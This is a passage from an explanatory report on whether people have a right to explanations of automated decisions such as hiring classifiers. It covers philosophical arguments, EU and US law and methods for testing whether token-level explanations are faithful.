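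Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. Someone might object that a job application is neither, because the applicant doesn't yet work there and can apply elsewhere. Vredenburgh would count private institutions as non-voluntary if they distribute goods that matter to justice, because people can't reasonably do without those goods. This is plausible for the job market as a whole but less so for one employer, and she leaves open how many labour-market decisions require an explanation. She also thinks a single credit decision has higher stakes than a single employer's decision about an application. So the applicant with the chess club can't assume that the right covers her.

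The need for explanations is harder to establish. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with only that colour as evidence. If that was enough to file a complaint, why should employers have to provide explanations, which cost more?

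Vredenburgh answers that most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, as Behm did. Someone who learns that an employer turned her down over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. She can't dispute the employer's reason for using the score until she knows what it is. This is a good answer, but it supports giving applicants legal help at least as strongly as it supports giving them explanations. Behm's father could file a complaint because of what he knew, and a list of weighted words wouldn't have taught that to anyone else. The need for a reason is much clearer once somebody has to judge the complaint and asks what the personality test has to do with the job.

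Vredenburgh acknowledges that the burden of providing explanations creates a dilemma. A simple explanation may not help people because it leaves out the factors that mattered, while a detailed one may be useful only to experts. The employer could tailor explanations to each person, but this would require a great deal of data and record-keeping. She proposes requiring a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, and giving people free access to experts who can help them use it. She compares these experts to welfare caseworkers, who can tell claimants which signature is missing and can also take their side.

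A general description of a rule can help people correct mistaken decisions. The Australian government used an algorithm that divided each welfare claimant's yearly income evenly into fortnights and sent a debt notice if the fortnightly figure was too high for the benefits received. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work, so their actual income varied between fortnights. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken notices without a detailed account of why they received one.

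That remedy worked because the algorithm's rule could be stated in a sentence. A neural text classifier may have no such rule. Vredenburgh points to techniques that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and to tools that state the weight of each criterion in a decision. She considers such explanations possible and easy to produce. They are easy to produce, but one method gave Smith College a weight of 0 in the CV example and another gave it −0.15, so these tools may not provide all that her argument requires. She accepts that some procedures may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions. If such a procedure distributes serious harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to comply with it, she thinks the right to an explanation rules it out. She allows more abstraction when the procedure distributes benefits.

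An interview is a benefit, so the employer may be able to satisfy the applicant with a description such as "we score relevant experience and qualifications". This would be short, easy to give and true of most applications, but it would omit the phrases, which were the only reason this applicant didn't get an interview. A description specific enough to mention them would serve her better. The employer would then owe her a reason for counting them, and it is hard to think of one it could decently give.

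Vredenburgh also wants people to have causal explanations of the outcomes that a rule is meant to promote, so that they can plan. An applicant might learn, for example, which kinds of training tend to make people good at warehouse work. From a list of weighted words, the applicant in the CV example would instead learn that she could get an interview by removing both phrases. She would be hiding where she studied, and the employer would go on using the same classifier.

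### The argument from legitimate authority

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the public instead of the individual. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Computational systems concentrate this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform pre-trial detention, can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers which understanding of fairness to adopt. Before such software existed, nobody could do this except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

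Some of this power is governing power, which Lazar defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. He argues that when the stakes are high, good results are not enough to make governing power acceptable. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, including clear rules and a chance to contest decisions, and have the right to govern, which he grounds in democratic authorisation. The people who authorise them must therefore be able to find out whether the powerful meet these standards. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement and argues that the powerful can meet it only if they can explain their decisions.

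To show why authority depends on publicity, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. If you can't tell a constable from any other stranger, Lazar doubts that the order gives you a reason to obey. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

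This leads to a different duty from Vredenburgh's. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, though also to decision subjects. They don't have to explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to explain their decisions when the community asks. Sometimes they can do this by explaining the system as a whole. The explanation must enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using their power legitimately, which doesn't require understanding every detail.

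*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that a system's operators would have to show what its decision rules are, that its training data are suitable as evidence, that its process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. An employer couldn't show most of this with highlighted CVs. Highlighting "Smith College" in red doesn't show whether the classifier learned from twenty years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred men. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which draws on Lazar, treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy. It calls for reasons that the public can understand, or credible substitutes for them, but doesn't require every output to be "mechanically dissectible".

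This may not apply to the employer in the CV example. Lazar's clearest cases are government agencies and the companies that police speech online. An employer choosing whom to interview has power over applicants, but it would be a stretch to say that it governs them, and few people think that a private firm needs democratic authorisation to hire. It is more plausible that the classifier's supplier governs them. If hundreds of employers use its product, its choice of training data affects who gets interviews across a whole industry, much as the company behind COMPAS affects who is detained.

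A more general objection is that citizens already live under many rules they can't check. Few could assess the trials behind a new medicine, so they rely on a regulator to do it. If a competent regulator can inspect hiring classifiers on everyone's behalf, it isn't clear why the public also needs an explanation. Lazar could reply that people must at least be able to understand what the regulator checked and whether it had the power to act. That seems right, but the public would then need an explanation of the inspection rather than of the classifier, and the regulator might need only test results.

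This approach has an unsettling consequence for the decision subject. Lazar says that when a procedure is illegitimate, the community always has a valid complaint, but the person it was used on often has none if the decision was right on its merits. The chess player does have a complaint on the merits, because she would have had an interview if not for two irrelevant phrases. Yet the employer could give a full public account of its system without ever telling her that those phrases lost her the interview.

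### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that institutions must justify themselves on terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also think it is arbitrary to require more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in the social and natural sciences.

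The CV example shows why an explanation might be unnecessary. Most importantly, the classifier should stop counting women's clubs and colleges against people, and the employer could do this by testing and fixing it. The applicant would benefit without seeing any highlighted words. She might even be better off, since she wouldn't have to find the defect herself, argue about it with the company that had just rejected her, and wait for an answer.

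The example also shows how testing can fail. An auditor who thought to test only the chess club phrase would replace it, see no change, and clear the classifier. The applicant might connect the two phrases immediately if the software marked them both, but single-phrase occlusion would not do that.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. That doesn't obviously follow. If bad decisions are scattered, nobody knows beforehand which applicants have received one, so giving everyone a right to an explanation may be the most practical way to reach those few people. The case for the right would then depend on what explanations cost and how often they help someone find the defect rather than mislead them. Both can be measured, at least in part,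 so philosophical argument alone is unlikely to settle whether the right is justified.

The dispute is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Lazar wants the powerful to be able to explain themselves when the community calls on them to. Vredenburgh, discussing discrimination, thinks it more effective to require a justification once a troubling pattern has come to light than to demand the motives behind every decision in advance. Under either proposal, an employer would have to keep the means of explaining a decision, including the version of the classifier it used, and to explain when someone has grounds to ask, but it would not have to attach a coloured CV to each rejection. This duty seems much easier to defend than a duty to explain everything to everyone, although an applicant who receives no information may find it hard to show that she has grounds to ask.

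### Accuracy, and the comparison with human recruiters

Another sceptical argument is that people should care more about whether decisions are correct than about whether anyone can explain them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports one team of researchers' view that algorithms can often outperform human decision-makers, and that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate people may harm social welfare. The magazine adds that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which would need clear evidence in fields such as hiring.

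Good evidence of a classifier's accuracy is hard to get in hiring, because the employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It may instead measure accuracy by agreement with past recruiters, which a classifier can achieve by copying their prejudices.

Overall accuracy can also hide a serious wrong to a small group. Suppose 2,000 people apply, twenty of their CVs mention a women's club or college, and the classifier wrongly rejects all twenty. This lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point. It could still be much more accurate than the recruiters it replaced, and the employer could truthfully cite that as a reason to prefer it to them, a reason no list of weighted words could provide. But that wouldn't justify preferring this classifier to a corrected version that ignores those mentions. The title *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) seems fair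 here, since the twenty applicants need someone to find out why the errors fell on them.

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too, and argue that AI is in some respects little worse and in others better. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. A recruiter who puts the CV aside because of the chess club may sincerely believe that the applicant seemed "not quite the right fit", and people accept that kind of answer from recruiters every day. On this argument, they should also accept an equally vague answer from an employer that uses a classifier.

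One could resist this in at least two ways. The first is to conclude that recruiters should explain themselves better and leave the standard for classifiers unchanged. The second is to argue that classifiers should meet a higher standard, as Günther and Kasirzadeh do in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They give two arguments for a double standard and specify two kinds of situation that call for one.

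The CV example suggests some grounds for a higher standard. An employer can run four versions of a CV through a classifier in a few seconds. Nobody can do this with a recruiter, who will remember the earlier versions. An employer that can easily find out what changed the result has less excuse for not knowing. A prejudiced recruiter also affects only the applications they handle, and a colleague may take a different view, but a defect in a widely sold classifier affects the same applicant at one employer after another. On the other hand, Zerilli and colleagues could point out that the same ease of testing makes the classifier less opaque than the recruiter. So the comparison supports asking more of employers that use classifiers, but mainly that they run tests they could never run on their staff.

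### Whether the stakes decide the matter

People often say that someone has a right to an explanation of a decision only when the stakes are high. *Algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, 2024) discusses this claim. It is attractive because it doesn't require an explanation for every email a spam filter blocks, but applying it requires deciding whose stakes count and over what period.

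A single rejection may do an applicant very little harm if she has nine other applications under way. But if all ten employers use the same classifier, her CV may fail ten times for the same reason, and each employer will see only a modest decision about one interview. Vredenburgh thinks personalised explanations matter less where banks use a variety of scoring models, because no single set of criteria then controls access to loans. By the same reasoning, what an employer owes an applicant depends partly on which products other employers have bought, which the applicant is in no position to find out.

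Lazar argues that a social media platform's decision to promote or demote one post may matter little to the person who wrote it, while its decisions taken together can shape public debate. He concludes that explanations are more urgent at the aggregate level in such cases. An aggregate explanation might satisfy someone whose joke disappeared, but probably not someone whose announcement of a demonstration disappeared on the morning of the event, even though the platform may have applied the same rule to both posts. A platform would have to sort decisions into high-stakes and low-stakes types in advance, and it will misclassify some of them.

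A finding of academic misconduct is a clearer case, because it does lasting harm. By Vredenburgh's method, a university should not use an opaque procedure here if students have no opportunity to learn how to comply with it. A student can obey a rule against handing in an essay that a language model wrote. But if the university in practice punishes any essay that its detector scores above 0.9, she would have to avoid sentences that the detector associates with machines, and she can't know which those are. Highlighting the suspicious sentences afterwards would show her which ones raised the score this time, but it wouldn't give the university a reason to believe that she hadn't written them. The university would have to look at her drafts or talk to her about the essay to find one.

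## What does the law require to be explained or audited?

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. American rules rely more on notices, bias statistics and lawsuits. Legislators wrote most of these rules without considering token-level explanations, such as highlighted words, so a deployer has to work out whether such an explanation would meet them.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

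The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, which includes the contents of a CV. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

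The main authority on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

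The agency had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, even though the agency had given her no further information. The customer sued again, and the next court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it used, its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

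The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But a complicated system does not excuse an organisation from this duty. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

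This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. For the CV with the women's chess club and Smith College, the employer could tell the applicant in one sentence that she would have got an interview if both phrases had been replaced with neutral wording. She could not learn this from the Shapley values or the zeros from occlusion. So highlighted words could help an employer meet Article 15(1)(h), but they are unlikely to be enough without the cut-off and an explanation of what would have changed the result.

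The words "actually applied" are the closest EU law comes to requiring that explanations be faithful. The court was dealing with an agency whose explanation apparently didn't match its own decision, and held that the agency must explain the procedure that produced the real result. On that reasoning, an employer that sends an applicant a highlighted copy of her CV has not complied if the highlights misdescribe its classifier, even if she finds them clear and convincing. But the judgment doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be or how anyone should test it. It also requires the explanation to be concise, and a concise account of a neural network will nearly always leave something out. Regulators and national courts will have to decide which omissions matter.

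According to the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the organisation used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the organisation used them. The press release isn't binding, but the addition matters for text classifiers because a job applicant already knows that the employer used her CV and wants to know how the classifier assessed it. The phrase "procedure and principles" probably covers this anyway.

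The court in Vienna had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough information for the customer to verify it. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not include this requirement in its answer. The customer is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but not necessarily to enough information to verify it.

A regulator or court may be able to check the explanation for the applicant. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. An authority could therefore inspect a hiring classifier in detail while the applicant received only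 the sentence about the two phrases. This seems sensible, provided that the authority has staff who can tell whether the sentence is true.

### When a decision counts as automated

A 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA made it harder for an employer to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because its recruiter, not its classifier, chose whom to interview. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. They add that a human who merely passes on the result doesn't change this, because the human needs the training and authority to depart from it.

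If a classifier ranked an applicant so low that the recruiter never opened their letter, the applicant has a good argument that the ranking decided their application. An applicant probably can't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the recruiter read their CV carefully alongside the score.

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including new wording for Article 22. The Parliament and Council were still negotiating these amendments when separate changes to the AI Act took effect in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

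### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a person takes a real part. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, which she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She then has a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the deployer, covering the role that the system played and the main elements of the decision.

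Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In education, Wendehorst and Dorffner list systems that assess learning outcomes and systems that detect forbidden behaviour during tests. A detector that a university runs on take-home essays is harder to classify, because writing an essay over three weeks may not count as taking a test.

It is also unclear how much the output must have influenced the decision. The recital accompanying Article 86 refers to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a broader reading that covers any use capable of materially influencing the result, since Article 86 would otherwise add little to the GDPR. The Act exempts some systems in Annex III from high-risk status, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. They think a deployer can't avoid explaining a decision by claiming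 that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way, but that Article 86 doesn't apply if the provider has properly classified the system as exempt. This gives providers a reason to describe their products as minor aids, though the authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that chose it to get round the rules.

Highlighted words could help a deployer explain the main elements of a decision. They wouldn't show the system's role, such as whether the classifier rejected the CV outright, moved it down a list, or gave the recruiter a score that she ignored. Article 86 doesn't mention accuracy, but according to its recital, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an explanation that misstates the reasons can't do that. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court would probably require the explanation to be true. Article 86 applies only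 where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant rejected by software alone would normally rely on the GDPR.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

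The Digital Omnibus does not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, at least on the wording. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. The recital explaining the delay, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the reason that standards and national authorities weren't ready for the duties in those three sections. It mentions no delay to the right to an explanation.

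But applicants may get little from Article 86 before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the postponed part of the Act. An employer could argue that no hiring classifier is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators who postponed three sections could have postponed this article too. The applicant's argument fits the structure of the Act better, but the employer's is arguable, and a court may have to decide.

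Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the relevant part of Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, an employer could buy a classifier in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 for as long as it keeps the product. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex extends this grace period to further units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

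An applicant may also not know that a high-risk system was involved in the decision. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them, but this requirement is among those postponed. The Act's list of infringements with fixed maximum fines omits Article 86, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, so any penalty for ignoring a request depends on what each member state has enacted.

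The Act covers examining systems as well as explaining decisions. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a high-risk system has infringed fundamental rights, a public body that protects those rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. This testing doesn't require token-level explanations, though the testers might use some to decide what to test.

### Reasons for removing a post

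Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote a user's content, or suspend the account, because they consider the content illegal or contrary to their terms. In the statement, the service must give the facts it relied on, the law or contractual term it applied, and why the content falls under it. It must also disclose any use of automated means and explain how to challenge the decision.

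Suppose a platform's classifier flags "Bring torches" in the announcement of a demonstration as incitement to arson, and the platform deletes the post. Highlighting those two words would help the post's author, who could reply that it was a candlelit march and some people preferred to carry torches. But Article 17 would still require the platform to name its rule and explain why the words break it, which highlighting doesn't do. An accurate sentence about the words and the rule could meet that requirement without any token scores.

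Article 17 requires a kind of faithfulness, because the facts in the statement must be those on which the platform relied. If the classifier reacted to the name of the organising group, a statement that gives the torches as the reason is false, even if the torches would have been a good enough reason. The requirement concerns the decision rather than the inside of the model, so a platform that knows only that its classifier returned "incitement, 0.93" may struggle to meet it. Other articles of the same Act require very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and undergo audits. Those duties concern the service as a whole, so an explanation of one deleted post is mostly irrelevant to them.

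### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an audit instead of an explanation. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist discretionary hiring or promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

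The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each category's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. For an employer with 2,000 applicants, the comparison by sex might look like this.

| Category | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
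| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 270 | 0.27 | 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90 |

If the tool only gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median. This calculation does not use the employer's own cut-off, although that cut-off may decide who gets an interview.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Employers often compare the ratio with 0.80, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal guidelines, so 0.90 would reassure them. But suppose the classifier wrongly rejected twenty of the women for mentioning a women's club or college. Correcting the fault would raise the number of women selected from 270 to 290 and the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97. Both ratios are above 0.80, so the published audit would give the employer no particular reason to look for the fault.

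Local Law 144 requires the notice to candidates to describe the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. It does not require anyone to explain an individual result, so it requires no token-level explanation and sets no standard for how faithful one must be.

Compliance has been hard to determine. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices from 13. They couldn't conclude that the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool "substantially assists" a decision, and an employer that decides it doesn't isn't required to publish anything. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential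 violations among the same companies.

### California and Colorado

California has separate rules on employment and privacy. The employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and they allow an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, to be considered when someone brings a claim. They don't give rejected applicants a right to an explanation. An employer could offer a highlighted CV in its defence, but the legal question would still be whether the employer discriminated.

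The privacy regulations are closer to the GDPR. From January 2027, businesses within their scope must notify people before using technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring. On request, they must also explain the technology's logic and how they used its output. The explanation has to let the person understand how the technology processed their information to produce that output. Highlighted words could help with this if they are faithful, since a false description wouldn't help the person understand the process. However, the regulations don't prescribe a test of faithfulness. An employer may also fall outside these duties if it gives a recruiter real control over the decision.

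California's September 2026 legislation also addresses firing by AI alone and the registration of auditors. Highlighted words have little bearing on either, because they don't show whether a manager took part in a dismissal or whether an auditor is competent.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far the AI system contributed, and what data it used. Deployers also had to offer a chance to correct errors and appeal. A highlighted CV could help a deployer identify the principal reasons, but the deployer would still have to state them. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 while politicians continued to debate whether to replace it. Employers there should check the current text before relying on these duties or that date.

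### Two lawsuits over hiring software

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that employers using them rejected him more than a hundred times. Workday denies this. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim. The court did not find in either order that the software discriminates.

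These claims don't oblige Workday to explain any particular rejection. They depend mainly on how applicants in different groups fared, and statistics are better evidence of that than CVs with influential words highlighted. Token-level explanations might still suggest which feature of a tool to investigate, such as its use of graduation dates, which reveal a person's age.

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, relies on credit-reporting law instead. Erin Kistler and another applicant allege that Eightfold, which sells software for ranking candidates, compiles reports on them that fall under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. They say it did so without the disclosures the Act requires or a proper chance to dispute mistakes. The complaint does not establish that the Act applies or that Eightfold broke it.

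If the Act applies, applicants could see the information in such a report and have errors corrected. The report would have to be accurate about the person, which is different from an explanation being faithful to the model. A highlight might faithfully show that the graduation year "2009" lowered an applicant's score, but the report would still be wrong if she had graduated in 2019.

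## How can a token-level explanation be tested for faithfulness?

EU law requires an employer to explain the procedure it actually applied, but there is no list of a neural network's true reasons to check a highlighted CV against. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. Some remove the highlighted words and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Others build a classifier whose reasons they already know and check whether an explanation method identifies those reasons.

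### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures that researchers still use widely. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the rationale, and $m$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it chose for the full text.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester removes the rationale. It should be large if the classifier relied on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the rationale so, confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices.

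The classifier gave the CV that listed the women's chess club and Smith College a 0.40 probability of an interview and a 0.60 probability of rejection.

| Rationale | Rejection, full CV | Rejection, rationale replaced | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's chess club" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Smith College" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both phrases | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A highlight on "Smith College" alone rightly fails this test, because it omits a phrase that was enough to lower the score even without "Smith College". To calculate sufficiency, suppose a text containing only the two phrases has a 0.55 probability of rejection. The pair's sufficiency is then 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, so the pair does well on both measures.

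A long rationale can do well on both measures without being informative. If software highlights the whole CV, sufficiency is 0, and removing every word will probably change the score a lot. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length. One version uses as many top-scored tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. Another averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a 300-token letter, that means removing 3, 15, 30, 60 and 150 tokens.

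The scores also need a baseline, such as the effect of removing random tokens. On film reviews, removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for random tokens. On pairs of short sentences, the drops were 0.437 and 0.081. A comprehensiveness of 0.19 would therefore be good for the reviews but poor for the sentence pairs, so a regulator could not set one pass mark for every classifier. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

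### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues, two of whom had written one of the sceptical papers, conclude that the weights generally don't. This is probably because a network mixes information between tokens before it computes most of its attention weights. The numbers representing "Smith" may therefore already include information from "women's" when the model gives them a high weight.

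Their own results support the sceptics. Attention scored lower on comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME in all seven datasets. On reading comprehension questions, attention matched the passages people marked as evidence better than LIME did. But removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036, compared with 0.213 for LIME and 0.029 for random tokens. An applicant or a recruiter would have preferred the attention highlights, even though they were barely better than chance at finding the words that affected the output.

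### Damaged texts

This evidence against attention comes from deleting words. Deletion has a serious weakness, which is that the score may change because the sentence is broken, even if the deleted words didn't matter. If the analyst deletes "Smith College" and "women's chess club" from "I studied at Smith College and captained the women's chess club", the classifier receives "I studied at and captained the", which is unlike any CV in its training data.

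Sufficiency is more vulnerable to this problem than comprehensiveness. A text containing only "women's chess club" and "Smith College" lists no work experience, so a sensible classifier would reject it. It would reject a text containing only "Microsoft Excel" and "full driving licence" for the same reason. If both texts get a 0.55 probability of rejection, the sufficiency score of 0.05 doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the women's club or the college. Almost any short rationale will seem sufficient for a rejection, because a sensible classifier would reject an almost empty CV.

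*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows this effect in small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting KernelSHAP's top tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.658, compared with 0.195 for random tokens. Replacing the tokens with a mask symbol gave 0.584 for KernelSHAP and 0.297 for random tokens. The advantage over chance shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, although the model and the explanation method were the same. Part of the score with masks probably came from the model's reaction to the mask symbol itself.

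Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to any test that depends on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) Two classifiers could give every real CV the same score but react differently to damaged ones, so the same highlights would pass for one classifier and fail for the other. They also point out that a tester can define the alterations so that a chosen explanation method gets a perfect score. For example, calculating the comprehensiveness of a single token is the same as calculating its occlusion score, so occlusion always picks the best token when the test removes one token at a time.

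One way around the problem is to retrain the model on data with the top-ranked features removed, so that text with gaps resembles what it was trained on. But the tester then learns about a different model from the one used to reject the applicant. Another is for an analyst to write neutral replacements by hand, as in the CV example. This is probably the best method for a single disputed decision, but it is slow and somebody has to defend the wording.

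Rawal and colleagues test an explanation without altering any records. They find real records that resemble the person's on the top-ranked features and check whether the model gave them the same output. This works for tabular data, where they tried it, but it could mislead for CVs. Smith College is in Northampton, so many CVs that mention one will mention the other. If a classifier rejected CVs for mentioning the college, "Northampton" would also predict rejections quite well, and an explanation that highlighted it could pass the test even if the classifier ignored the word.

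### Planting the answer

A tester who already knows what the classifier relies on doesn't have to infer it from damaged texts. Testers usually arrange this by planting a shortcut in the training data. A developer might add a meaningless word to many of the letters labelled "unsuitable" and then train the classifier. If it rejects even excellent letters that contain the word, the developer knows the reason for those rejections and can count how often an explanation method ranks the word first. This check on the classifier is essential because, if it hadn't learned the shortcut, a method could fail the test for correctly ignoring the word.

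*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers and applied it to many versions of the four most popular explanation methods. Some versions that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the shortcut than those it had considered superior. A method's reputation, or its success on someone else's test, is therefore weak evidence that it will explain a deployer's own classifier faithfully.

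Delaunay instead put a rule that determined the answer in the models' instructions. The models read a routine medical note and decided how urgently the patient needed care. Under the rule, they had to answer "immediate" if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The rule varied from case to case. He kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. The smallest model obeyed in about a third of cases and the larger ones in at least 88%. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were code words, over 22 to 28 tests per row on four models.

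| Rule | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| The note must contain both code words | 100% | 98% | 100% |

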